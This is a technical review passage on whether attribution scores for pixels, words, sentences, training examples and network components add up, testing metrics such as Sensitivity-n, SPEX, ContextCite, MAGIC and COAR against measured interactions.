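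Zhang, Li and colleagues' main network counts the pixels of several colors and predicts the most common one. The true scores are +1 for pixels of the winning color, −1 for pixels of the other colors and 0 for the background. Pixel effects add up in the raw counts, but they measured the probability of the winning color, and on that scale the effects interact.

Sensitivity-n had a second source of error because it replaced removed pixels with black. The network ignores its usual dark grey background, but any unfamiliar color, including black, activates extra channels that disturb the counts. The metric therefore partly measured the network's response to a color it was not designed for. Ordinary networks may have a similar problem when tests blank out pixels.

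Zhang, Li and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by how well they matched the true scores, and again by their average Sensitivity-n over all subset sizes. They report that the two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.65 with the disturbance and 0.81 without it. However, the correlations calculated from their printed rankings are only 0.02 and 0.43. With the disturbance, GradCAM ranks last against the true scores but third on Sensitivity-n, while IBA ranks second and seventh, respectively.

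Sensitivity-n did not reliably recover the true ranking by either set of figures, but the cause is less clear. The change between the two comparisons can't be attributed to the disturbance alone, because eight methods are too few for a precise rank correlation and the comparisons use different true scores. One counts only the pixels that support the winning color, and the other counts all relevant pixels. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the disturbance from those of the interactions caused by the probability scale.

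A second hand-built network has much stronger interactions. It counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30, so removing 30 white pixels changes nothing. With a divisor of 2, it would compute the XOR of all the pixels. Every white pixel matters equally, but the usual Sensitivity-n would give even the true scores a correlation near zero for many subset sizes. For example, if a tenth of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image are white and half of all pixels are removed at random, the number of white pixels removed has a standard deviation of about 34. This is more than the divisor of 30, so the output carries almost no information about the sum of the removed pixels' scores.

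Zhang, Li and colleagues recognized this problem and changed the metric. They removed pixels one at a time and counted the steps at which the output changed. This count equals the number of white pixels removed, which is exactly additive. The modified Sensitivity-n ranked eleven methods in the same order as the true scores, a rank correlation of 1.00. This shows that the metric works once the interaction is removed from the outcome, but it is not evidence that Sensitivity-n works when interactions are present.

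### Choosing the true scores when units interact

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested faithfulness correlation and three other metrics in a similar way. They trained decision trees on synthetic images of simple shapes. A tree makes each prediction through a series of tests on single pixels, so they treated the tested pixels as the perfect explanation and weighted each one by how well its test separated the training data. Even the best of the four metrics was 30% away from the value expected for a perfect explanation. They left out Sensitivity-n because they regarded it as a pass-or-fail property.

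They conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use, but the result has other possible explanations. A tree reaches a leaf only if every test on the path has the required result. This is an AND, so even the best additive scores fall short of a correlation of 1. Their weights also measure how useful a pixel was across the training data, which can differ from how much the prediction changes when that pixel is removed.

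Choosing the true scores is generally difficult in these tests. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, planted redundancy by optimizing two image patches until either one alone produced the same output as both. They count equal credit for the two patches as correct, although removing either patch alone has no effect.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built networks that compute AND and OR and scored attribution methods by their squared distance from the scores they had chosen as true. On the hand-built OR network, integrated gradients had an error of 0.000, compared with 0.064 for LIME with linear regression. Given enough samples, a correlation metric that drew and weighted its subsets as LIME does could not rank integrated gradients above LIME, because LIME's regression would achieve the highest possible correlation. A disagreement between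 such a metric and the chosen true scores would not show which of them was wrong. Heidari and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing predictions with measured outcomes, so they do not have to decide how to divide credit between interacting units.

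## Measurements on trained networks: input features

Planted tasks show how much interactions can lower a score, but not how strong interactions are in networks trained for other purposes. Interaction strength is easiest to measure for input features, because researchers can mask tens of thousands of subsets of a single input without retraining the network, which would add noise.

### Sensitivity-n curves

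Ancona and colleagues designed Sensitivity-n after two attribution methods gave different results for a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while occlusion, the leave-one-out method for pixels, did not. When the researchers removed pixels in order of score, following occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but following integrated gradients' ranking had more effect after about 20 pixels. They suggested that removing a single pixel from the middle has little effect, but removing several together lowers the output.

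Ancona and colleagues then measured how this correlation changes with n, the number of features removed, for image and text classifiers ranging from shallow networks to Inception V3, a large image network. In every experiment, the correlation for occlusion started at 1, because occlusion scores are the effects of single removals, and fell steadily as n grew. The decline shows that single removals predict the effect of a joint removal less well as more features are removed. It doesn't show the highest correlation that any scores could reach, because other scores might do better than occlusion. For large sets of features, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, a faster method that usually approximates integrated gradients.

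High scores are easier to interpret, since no additive method can exceed the ceiling. On a shallow network that classified film reviews from the IMDB dataset, all the methods agreed and had the highest possible correlation at almost every n. Ancona and colleagues concluded that this network was nearly linear, with each word contributing independently of its context. The conclusion is sound for the removals they tested, up to about 80% of the features, but it may not apply to other networks that classify the same reviews.

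### Pixels and tiles

Larger image networks gave much lower scores. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) tested ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on 1,000 photographs, with 100 random masks per photograph for each subset size. With individual pixels masked, every attribution method scored in the lowest 10% of the scale. Masking tiles of 8 × 8 pixels raised the scores to about 30%. The output was the raw class score, so squashed probabilities can't explain the low values. Sampling error can't explain them either, because it is about 0.1 for one photograph but only about 0.003 for the average of 1,000.

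Grouping pixels strengthens the additive signal if neighbouring pixels have similar effects. Suppose each of the 64 pixels in a tile has an effect of β. The pixels contribute 64β² to the sum of squared effects when removed independently, but (64β)² when removed as a tile, because their effects add. The additive variance is therefore 64 times larger at the same p. If the effects within a tile have random signs, grouping gives no such gain on average.

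Random pixel masks also differ little at the scale of objects. At p = 0.5, a tile keeps 32 of its 64 pixels, give or take 4, so every pixel mask produces a similarly speckled copy of the whole photograph. A tile mask, by contrast, can remove an entire eye or wheel.

Errors in the attribution scores also average out within tiles. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods often got the sign of a pixel's effect wrong on Inception V3, which made their heatmaps noisy. If true effects are equal within each tile, but each pixel's score has an independent error with 99 times the variance of the true effects, the method factor is 0.10 for pixels and 0.63 for tiles. The score could then rise sixfold with no change in the ceiling.

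Grouping also eliminates interactions between pixels in the same tile, because the test keeps or removes each tile as a whole. For the function that needs units (1 or 2) and (3 or 4), the ceiling at p = 0.5 is 0.76. Merging unit 1 with 2 and unit 3 with 4 leaves an AND of two groups, which raises the ceiling to 0.82.

But grouping can also lower the ceiling by cancelling additive effects. For example, v = z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − z₄ + z₁z₃ has a ceiling of 0.98 at p = 0.5. Merging the same pairs cancels the four additive effects and leaves only the interaction, which lowers the ceiling to 0.82.

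Stronger signal, less noisy scores and a higher ceiling could all have contributed to the improvement that Schulz and colleagues found, so it does not measure how many interactions the tiles absorbed. Separating these contributions requires estimating the best additive prediction with a regression on random masks.

### How much variance a linear fit explains

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) provides such regressions for language models. It compares additive scores with the SPEX method, which looks for the largest interactions without listing every combination. The method chooses masks using an error-correcting code, so that the pattern of outputs identifies the features in a large interaction. This lets it handle inputs with about 1,000 features.

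They used three tasks:

- Sentiment: 160 film reviews, with words as features and DistilBERT, a small transformer, as the classifier. The output was the raw score for the positive class.
- DROP: 100 questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, with words as features.
- HotpotQA: 100 questions that require facts from several documents, with sentences as features.

A small Llama model answered the DROP and HotpotQA questions, and the output was a measure of how probable its original answer remained after masking. Kang and colleagues replaced masked features with a placeholder and tested each fit on 10,000 new masks per input. They drew these masks uniformly from all subsets, so p = 0.5.

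Their measure was R², the share of variance that a prediction explains. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average output. The table gives R² for a linear regression, SPEX and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. It also gives the square root of the linear regression's R², which is roughly the highest score a correlation metric can reach on the same masks.

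| Task | Features per input | Linear R² | Approximate ceiling | SPEX R² | SHAP R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Sentiment | 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.76 | −6.77 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.55 | −0.23 |
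| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.87 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.63 | −0.31 |

The linear R² is close to the additive share of the variance because the regressions used many more masks than features. Even for the longest reviews, with about 43,000 masks, estimation error should lower R² by only 0.01 to 0.02. Interactions therefore account for about 40% of the variance in long reviews and for half or more in most of the DROP and HotpotQA groups. SPEX identifies only some of these interactions. For reviews of 256 to 511 words, it explains 0.14 more of the variance than the linear fit, and interactions must also account for most of the 0.24 it leaves unexplained.

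These responses are far from the nearly linear ones that Ancona and colleagues found on film reviews. The two experiments differ in their masking and model outputs, but they suggest that additivity depends on the network as well as the task. Kang and colleagues discuss a review that contains "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although each word is negative without the other.

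For short inputs, Kang and colleagues could also fit every interaction up to a given size. On reviews of 8 to 15 words, adding pairs raised R² from 0.84 to 0.96, and adding triples raised it to 0.99. On HotpotQA contexts of 8 to 15 sentences, R² rose from 0.38 to 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with groups of four. The difference may arise because HotpotQA answers depend on combining facts from several sentences.

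### Why SHAP can do worse than a constant

Kang and colleagues found that summed SHAP values had a negative R² in 11 of the 17 length groups they tested, which means that predicting the average output for every mask would have been more accurate. SHAP could still score well on a correlation metric, because correlation ignores errors of scale and offset.

R² and the Pearson correlation can differ widely, as they do for an OR of four units. Each unit has a Shapley value of ¼, so the sum predicts 0.25 when only one unit is present, but the output is 1. At p = 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.25 and the output's variance is 0.059, which gives an R² of −3.3. The Pearson correlation still equals the ceiling of 0.52.

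Shapley values must add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty inputs, so their sums can be too high or too low overall for half-masked inputs. Errors in estimating the values for inputs with hundreds of features may have lowered R² further.

### The plateau of the linear fit

SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs per input. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this about tenfold by using a pattern in the interactions. When a large group of features interacts strongly, its smaller subsets usually do too. Their method has four steps:

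1. Draw masks uniformly and record the model's output for each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict the output from which features are present.
3. Convert the trees exactly into the products u_A from the variance decomposition at p = 0.5, and keep the largest terms.
4. Refit the coefficients of those terms by regression if this improves predictions on held-out data.

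About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on two of the tasks. Butler and colleagues tested the method on the three text tasks and on MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs. For MS-COCO, the model was CLIP, which matches images with text, and the features were 48 image patches plus the words of the caption.

| Task | Inputs tested | Features per input |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 20 | 256–512 words |
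| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences |
| MS-COCO | 50 | 60–85 patches and words |

The additive baseline was LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. ProxySPEX reconstructed the outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, measured by R² on 1,000 new masks per input. The advantage grew with the number of training masks, because LASSO stopped improving while ProxySPEX kept improving.

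This plateau is stronger evidence of interactions than the gap at any one sample size, because LASSO would have kept improving if a lack of data were the main problem.

The pattern among the interactions partly favors additive methods. Butler and colleagues found that interactions without average effects, as in XOR at p = 0.5, were uncommon in 20 examples each from Sentiment and MS-COCO. When they removed one feature from each of the largest terms, on average more than 80% of the resulting subsets were also among the largest. This measure is somewhat generous because single-feature terms meet the condition whenever the constant term is large. A stricter measure, which required every subset to be present, also supported the pattern, but its value declined as they included more terms.

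Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads and to training images, where the same question arises for other kinds of unit.

### Half-masked text is far from the original

All these R² values come from inputs with about half their features missing. For a review of 400 words, uniform sampling typically keeps 190 to 210 words, and almost never more than 250. The results therefore don't show whether summed attribution scores predict the effect of removing five words from the intact review.

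When only a few words are masked, the additive share could be higher if the classifier's output depends on every part of a phrase, or lower if a review repeats its verdict many times. Masking half the words also creates text unlike anything the classifier was trained on, so some of the interactions may reflect its response to placeholders.

### Sentences in a language model's context

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) found additive scores more successful for attributing a language model's statement to sentences in the text it was given. They deleted random sets of sentences, recorded the probability of the original statement, and used LASSO to predict the statement's log-odds from which sentences remained. They used the LASSO coefficients as the attribution scores.

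The ContextCite paper computed a linear datamodeling score (LDS) over context sentences instead of training examples. The tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, TyDi QA (questions about Wikipedia articles) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). The contexts averaged 42, 166 and 32 sentences respectively. The ContextCite method achieved a high LDS throughout. With only 32 masks per context, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity.

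In one example, a statement about the weather in Antarctica was based on a context of 98 sentences. Two of these sentences mattered, so the log-odds formed four clusters according to which of the two were present. The effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that so few masks work because only a small number of sentences matter for a typical statement. Having few relevant sentences would also leave fewer opportunities for interactions. However, they counted a sentence as relevant only if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. Two sentences that state the same fact could both fail this test, so the count may miss redundant sentences.

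The high LDS is consistent with the linear fits on HotpotQA, where an R² of 0.53 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.73. The LDS can also be higher because it compares ranks, which some interactions leave unchanged, and because the masks vary in size.

The method of removing sentences can itself create interactions between them. In the HotpotQA tests, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept a document's title if any of the document's sentences remained. The title's presence is therefore a logical OR of the sentences' presence, an interaction that exists before the language model processes the text.

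### Can a transformer be additive?

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that simplified transformers cannot represent additive functions of their tokens, except in trivial cases.

The proof uses a text that repeats one token. Attention averages the tokens' internal values, using weights that sum to 1. If all the tokens are the same, the average is the same whether there are two or ten, and so is everything computed from it. An additive function would have to change with each repetition. The argument extends to any number of layers.

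The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which tell a transformer each token's position. These could in principle let a network distinguish texts of different lengths, but Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size still could not learn the required correction for every possible text. They tested this on unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models. They generated texts from ten words with fixed weights and used the sum of the weights in each text to set the log-odds of its label. They then gave the trained models texts that repeated "perfect", which had a weight of 1.5. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant as the text grew, while ordinary fully connected networks followed the rising sum fairly well.

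The theorem is about all possible texts, but a counterfactual-correlation metric requires additivity only over subsets of one text. The theorem therefore sets no upper limit on the additive share for a given input, which can be 0.99 even when the function is not exactly additive.

Whether the argument applies depends on how researchers remove tokens. Leemann and colleagues also propose a model, SLALOM, which they prove a transformer can represent. SLALOM gives each token a value and an importance, and its output is the average value weighted by the exponential of importance. If all tokens and the placeholder have the same importance, the output is a plain average. Replacing a given token with the placeholder then changes the output by the same amount regardless of which other tokens have been replaced, so this transformer is exactly additive under masking. Deleting tokens instead shortens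 the input, which breaks additivity, but a test that always deletes the same number of tokens would still give a perfect correlation.

Unequal importance creates interactions even when placeholders replace the removed words. Suppose a text has two words, each with a value of 1 and four times the attention weight of a placeholder, which has a value of 0. The output is 8/8 = 1 with both words, 4/5 = 0.8 with one and 0 with neither, so the second word adds only a quarter as much as the first. This redundancy comes entirely from the averaging in attention, and it lowers the maximum correlation to 0.92 at p = 0.5.

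Leemann and colleagues also tested real reviews much closer to their intact form, removing at most ten tokens. SLALOM predicted the change in output with a mean squared error up to 70% lower than that of the best additive method. The additive methods had similar errors, which Leemann and colleagues suggest may be the lowest a linear prediction can reach. The test does not establish that limit, because they had fitted this version of SLALOM to small random removals, while competitors such as gradients were not fitted to removals. Fitting a linear regression to the same removals would show how much of SLALOM's advantage comes from modelling interactions.

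## Measurements on trained networks: training examples

Each measurement of v(S) for training data takes a training run, so few researchers have enough compute to fit a regression with one score per training example. Experiments that need less compute have had mixed results. Effects nearly add up when researchers remove a random 1% of the training set, but additive predictions often do much worse when researchers add or remove whole groups of related examples.

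### Estimating interactions from pairs of models

Saunshi and colleagues estimate the interaction weight without scoring any training example. They draw a random subset S, then make a second subset S′ by redrawing each example's membership with probability 1−ρ. The two subsets are identical at ρ = 1 and independent at ρ = 0. They train a model on each and multiply the two outputs. Averaged over many pairs, the product is

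average of v(S)·v(S′) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …,

where B₀ is the squared mean of v, B₁ is the variance from single-unit terms, and B_k is the variance from interactions among k units. Each unit in an interaction contributes one factor of ρ, so agreement between the models fades faster for larger interactions. Measuring the average at a few values of ρ and fitting a polynomial gives B₀ and B₁. Subtracting both from the value at ρ = 1, which is the mean of v², leaves the interaction weight. The number of models needed depends on the desired precision and not on the number of training examples.

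Saunshi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, training each model on 5,000 of them. For each of several values of ρ, they trained 12,000 models, using 600 pairs of subsets and ten seeds per subset. The output was the margin on each of 1,000 test images. They divided the interaction weight by the mean of v² to get a "normalized residual", which was below 0.1 for almost half of the test images. The fit was worse for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero. The estimates were somewhat noisy. When they halved the values of ρ between 0 and 1, the new residuals had a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the old ones.

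### The squared mean in the denominator

The normalized residual is a fraction of the mean of v², which equals the variance plus the squared mean, while the additive share concerns only the variance. A normalized residual of 0.1 therefore does not imply an additive share of 0.9. Suppose a test image has an average margin of 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of v² is then 10, so a normalized residual of 0.05 corresponds to an interaction weight of 0.5, which is half of the variance, and the ceiling is 0.71.

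Saunshi and colleagues also report the average product divided by the mean of v², which was above 0.9 for about 44% of the test images. They measured partial overlap at ρ = 0.2 or below, where a ratio that high is possible only if the squared mean of v is at least 87% of the mean of v². For these images, predicting the same margin for every subset would give a normalized residual of 0.13 or less, so their low residuals provide little information about whether the effects of training images add up.

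The squared mean could also explain why the fit looks worse near the decision boundary. The mean is close to zero there, so the normalized residual is close to the true share of variance due to interactions. Images that the models classify confidently could have an equally large share, but a larger squared mean would increase the denominator and make the residual look smaller. Leftover training noise may instead increase the residual, since it can raise the value at ρ = 1 without raising B₀ or B₁. The same fitted polynomial would give the additive share as B₁ divided by the variance.

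Even a small interaction weight allows large errors on chosen groups of examples. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the average effect of deleting m particular examples can differ from the additive prediction by up to the square root of the interaction weight, divided by (1−p)^(m/2). At p = 0.5 and m = 20, this bound is 1,024 times the square root of the interaction weight. Errors in real networks seem to be far below the bound. Saunshi and colleagues point out that in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, the effect of deleting examples grew roughly in proportion to their number, or more slowly.

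### Near-perfect scores for small removals

The best evidence for additivity comes from Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC. It computes the influence function, which earlier methods approximate, exactly by differentiating a trained model's loss through every step of training. They tested it on a small image network trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 300,000 instructions and answers.

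When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training examples, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. The predicted losses were also nearly the right size, which the LDS does not measure. The LDS was lower when they removed 20%.

These scores put a lower bound on the ceiling. If rank and Pearson correlations are related as they are for Gaussian data, the additive share averages at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on Gemma-2B for 1% removals. Other methods' low scores on the same subsets must then come mainly from their attribution scores, not from summing them. Two leading methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (an approximate influence function), reached only about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. Part of their shortfall may come from the fixed random seed, because they were designed to predict the average over seeds.

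The bound does not apply to larger removals. The ratio of pairwise interaction variance to additive variance is proportional to p(1−p) if the average effects stay about the same size, so it is about 25 times as large when half of the data is removed as when 1% is. The table is for a hypothetical output in which pairwise interactions account for half of the variance at p = 0.5.

| Share of examples removed | Additive share | Ceiling |
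|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 |

An LDS of 0.96 at 1% is therefore compatible with strong interactions at the retention fraction of one half that many evaluations use.

Ilyas and Engstrom call MAGIC "in some sense optimal among linear predictors", which is well supported for small removals. Its decline at 20% removal could come from a lower maximum score for any linear predictor, from scores that no longer match the average effects at p = 0.8, or from both. A regression fitted to outcomes with 20% removed could score higher than MAGIC, and the difference would show how much each cause contributes.

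### Groups of training data

When there are only a few units, researchers can retrain on a large share of all possible subsets. Heidari and colleagues did this for several tasks besides their planted relation-composition task.

The Sport–Music task used Qwen2-7B, a language model, fine-tuned on documents about fictional associations between sports and kinds of music. Each of the five associations had one group of four sport documents and one group of four music documents. The model was fine-tuned on 88 different subsets of these ten groups, with 80 background documents included in every run. The log-probability of the correct answers was predicted for held-out subsets.

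| Fitted model | R² on held-out subsets |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.579 |
| Linear plus the five sport–music pairs | 0.556 |
| Linear plus all pairs | 0.565 |
| Tensor network, single fit | 0.668 |
| Tensor networks, average of several | 0.734 |

The tensor networks predict better than the linear model, but the linear model's R² probably understates the additive share because estimation error lowers it. If the regression had 60 subsets to learn from, estimating ten effects would add about a fifth to its error, and the additive share would be about 0.65. The pair models have more coefficients to estimate, which adds more error and may be why they do no better than the linear model. The 15 repeats reuse the same 88 subsets, so their standard deviations (0.05 for the linear model and 0.08 for the single tensor network) do not measure how much the results would vary with new training runs.

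Separate evidence suggests that the groups interact. Heidari and colleagues listed the five pairs expected to interact most strongly, and both the tensor network and a pair model recovered four of them. The experiment therefore provides better evidence that the groups interact than of how strongly they do.

Two other tasks use simple classifiers instead of neural networks. AG News contains news articles on four topics, which Heidari and colleagues classified with naive Bayes, a method based on word counts. UCI HAR contains motion-sensor recordings of people doing everyday activities, and for these they used ridge regression. Each task had ten groups, and they trained a classifier on each of the 1,024 subsets without training noise. The output was the negative log-loss on test data. The table gives R² on the subsets not used to fit the models.

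| Task | Subsets observed | Linear | Polynomial | Kernel | Tensor network, CP | Tensor train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 128 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| AG News | 512 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| UCI HAR | 128 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| UCI HAR | 512 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The kernel column represents an approach that Zhenshuo Zhang and colleagues (2026) use to attribute a model's performance to its training tasks. A kernel model doesn't require the interactions to be listed, and on AG News it recovers almost everything the linear model misses.

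The AG News result is clear evidence against additivity, with a ceiling of about 0.72. The way Heidari and colleagues formed the groups probably explains it. They divided each topic's articles at random into two or three groups, so the groups within a topic are redundant, and a classifier trained without any of them has no examples of that topic. At least one topic is missing in this way from 57% of the subsets. If each missing topic lowered the output by the same amount and nothing else affected it, the additive share would be 0.58, close to the measured 0.52.

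The UCI HAR result is less informative. A regression with ten coefficients should hardly improve between 128 and 512 subsets, yet its R² rises from 0.24 to 0.60, and the polynomial does worse than the linear model on the larger sample. A few extreme subsets could cause such jumps, depending on whether they fall among the observed subsets or the test subsets. The empty subset is the most likely cause. In a related test on the same data, the linear model's typical error was 0.047 for Shapley values but only 0.001 for Banzhaf values. Shapley values give the empty subset about 50 times as much weight as Banzhaf values do, and a linear model that was wrong only on that subset, by about 0.47, would produce errors close to both figures. Much of the apparent interaction may therefore be only the difference between having some training data and having none.

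A third set of classifiers consists of logistic regressions that Heidari and colleagues trained on the internal representations of a small Qwen model, using ten groups of examples, three with reversed labels. A linear model fitted to random subsets had a typical error of 0.033 for Banzhaf values, which are average effects at p = 0.5, but 0.31 for leave-one-out effects, which are measured on the full training set. The kernel model's errors were 0.005 and 0.009. So a group's effect depended heavily on how much other data was present.

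In their largest fine-tuning experiment, they trained the language model RoBERTa on AG News 4,608 times, covering all 256 subsets of eight groups of training examples with several model settings and seeds. They then compared the attribution errors of a linear model and a tensor train. With 128 observed subsets, the median relative error for Banzhaf values was 0.170 for the linear model and 0.163 for the tensor train. A linear regression on uniformly drawn subsets estimates Banzhaf values directly, however strong the interactions are, so the similar errors are not evidence that the groups' effects on the network are additive.

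### Removing similar examples together

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested groups of training examples for which they expected summed scores to fail. Each group was a randomly chosen example plus those the model treated most similarly to it, 400 in all (100 for one small dataset). They removed each group, retrained the model and measured the change in its average test loss. They tested 50 groups in each of six settings, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a small image network on CIFAR-10.

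Their method adds a term for pairs to the influence function. Let δᵢ be the estimated shift in the model's parameters when example i is removed, and let H be the curvature matrix of the test loss. The predicted change from removing a group R is

Σ τᵢ + ½ Σ κᵢⱼ, with κᵢⱼ = δᵢᵀHδⱼ,

where the sums run over the members of R and over all ordered pairs of them. If two examples push the parameters in the same direction, κᵢⱼ is usually positive, and removing both raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that similar examples with the same label are redundant in this sense, while similar examples with different labels are complementary because together they help to locate the boundary between classes.

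The ordinary influence function's Spearman correlation with the retrained outcomes ranged from high on handwritten digits to near zero in the harder settings. Adding the pair term raised the correlation by up to 0.67 and gave the highest correlation of any method in all six settings.

This gain compares one list of scores with the same list plus a correction, so it does not measure how far the best additive scores fall short. With 50 groups and thousands of examples, some list of fixed scores could almost certainly match all 50 outcomes exactly, although it would be useless for new groups. In most of the settings, the scores came from EK-FAC, which did poorly on CIFAR-10 even for the random removals in the MAGIC experiments.

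The choice of output also favors the correction. In this formula, the parameter shifts are still additive, and all interactions come from the curvature of the loss. Training brings the average test loss fairly close to a minimum, where its slope is small, so curvature can dominate the change. There is no reason to expect the margin on a single test image to be near a minimum, so the same group of examples could have more nearly additive effects on it.

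Heo and colleagues also used the pair term to choose training data. From about 270,000 instruction examples, they selected 5% for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven test tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, below the 63.0 from a random choice. Adding examples one at a time, with a penalty for overlap with those already chosen, gave 66.9. Both influence-based selections used the same gradients and starting model, so the difference between their scores comes from accounting for interactions between examples. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the examples with the highest individual influence came from only a few classes.

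Butler and colleagues used their tree-based method, ProxySPEX, to look for individual interactions among CIFAR-10 training images. They found both redundant images and complementary ones, which they call synergistic. Both kinds of interaction therefore occur in an ordinary image dataset, but these examples are the strongest interactions found and do not show how much of the variance interactions explain.

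### Why the results differ

The fraction of data removed explains only part of the disagreement. Heo and colleagues removed 400 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, or 0.8%, slightly less than the 1% that Ilyas and Engstrom removed. But removing a random 1% takes out about one image from any cluster of 100 similar ones, and the other 99 still have the same effect on training. Removing an image with its nearest neighbors can take out most of the cluster. For the same network, the same scores can therefore have a high LDS on random subsets and poorly predict the effect of removing a group of neighbors.

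The size of the removed units also matters. A random half of CIFAR-10 contains 2,500 images of each class, give or take about 35. Even if the curve relating accuracy to the number of images in a class is steep, it is almost straight over such a narrow range, so the effects of single images nearly add up. In the AG News experiment by Heidari and colleagues, which also retains half, some topics are left complete and others empty. Additivity measured on single examples therefore does not show that the effects of whole sources or publishers add up.

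The output scale can widen the gap. Log-loss has no upper limit and can rise sharply when a training subset contains no examples of a class, so these subsets can account for a large share of the variance. A margin usually changes more evenly. The choice of scale matters less for small random removals, because any smooth function of the margin is nearly linear over a small range. This may be why MAGIC can predict losses so well.

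Duplicates are the hardest case to detect with random tests, because random subsets rarely lose every copy of a fact. If a fact appears in two training documents, removing a random 1% of the documents removes both copies in about one subset in 10,000. Removing half the documents removes both copies in about a quarter of subsets, but a fact with 20 copies still loses all of them in only about one subset in a million.

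## Measurements on trained networks: internal components

Because ablation requires no retraining, researchers can test hundreds of thousands of random removals of internal components on one network. Shah and colleagues did this for convolutional filters and rows of weight matrices. Their summed scores predicted the outcomes fairly well with up to 15% of the components removed. Experiments on attention heads have found stronger interactions, partly because some heads take over when others are missing.

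### Why components interact

A convolutional filter responds to one small pattern wherever it occurs in an image. A row of a weight matrix computes one of the numbers that a layer passes on. An attention head moves information from one position in a text to another. Researchers ablate filters and rows by setting their weights to zero, and heads by zeroing or replacing their output.

Components in successive layers often work only together. If a filter responds only to a pattern that an earlier filter detects, removing either one has the same effect as removing both. Later components can also compensate for a missing one, which creates redundancy. Normalization layers also create interactions because they rescale many activations together, so removing one component changes the scale of the others.

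Part of the architecture is additive, however. In transformers and residual networks such as ResNet-50, each block adds its output to a running total that later blocks take as input. Interactions come from how later blocks and the output calculation process this total.

### Fitted scores on vision and language networks

Shah and colleagues fitted scores with their regression method, COAR, on three vision networks and two language models.

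| Network and data | Component | Number | Share ablated in fitting | Ablations used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | filter | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | filter | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), ImageNet | weight row | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |
| GPT-2, short stories | weight vector | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | block of ten weight vectors | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 |

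The output was the margin of the correct answer, which for GPT-2 was averaged over all the tokens of a story. The table gives the component correlation on new random ablations, averaged over test examples.

| Network | Correlation, by share ablated in the test |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.74 (10%), 0.70 (12.5%), 0.68 (15%) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.65 (5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.89 (1%), 0.85 (2.5%), 0.83 (5%) |
| Phi-2 | 0.66 (1%), 0.66 (2.5%), 0.58 (5%) |

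Shah and colleagues compared COAR with four baselines on the vision networks: leave-one-out, a gradient-based estimate of leave-one-out effects, and two methods that adapt integrated gradients to components, neuron conductance and internal influence. COAR had the highest correlation on all three networks at every share of components ablated. On ResNet-50, its correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best baseline. Neuron conductance and internal influence had low correlations throughout.

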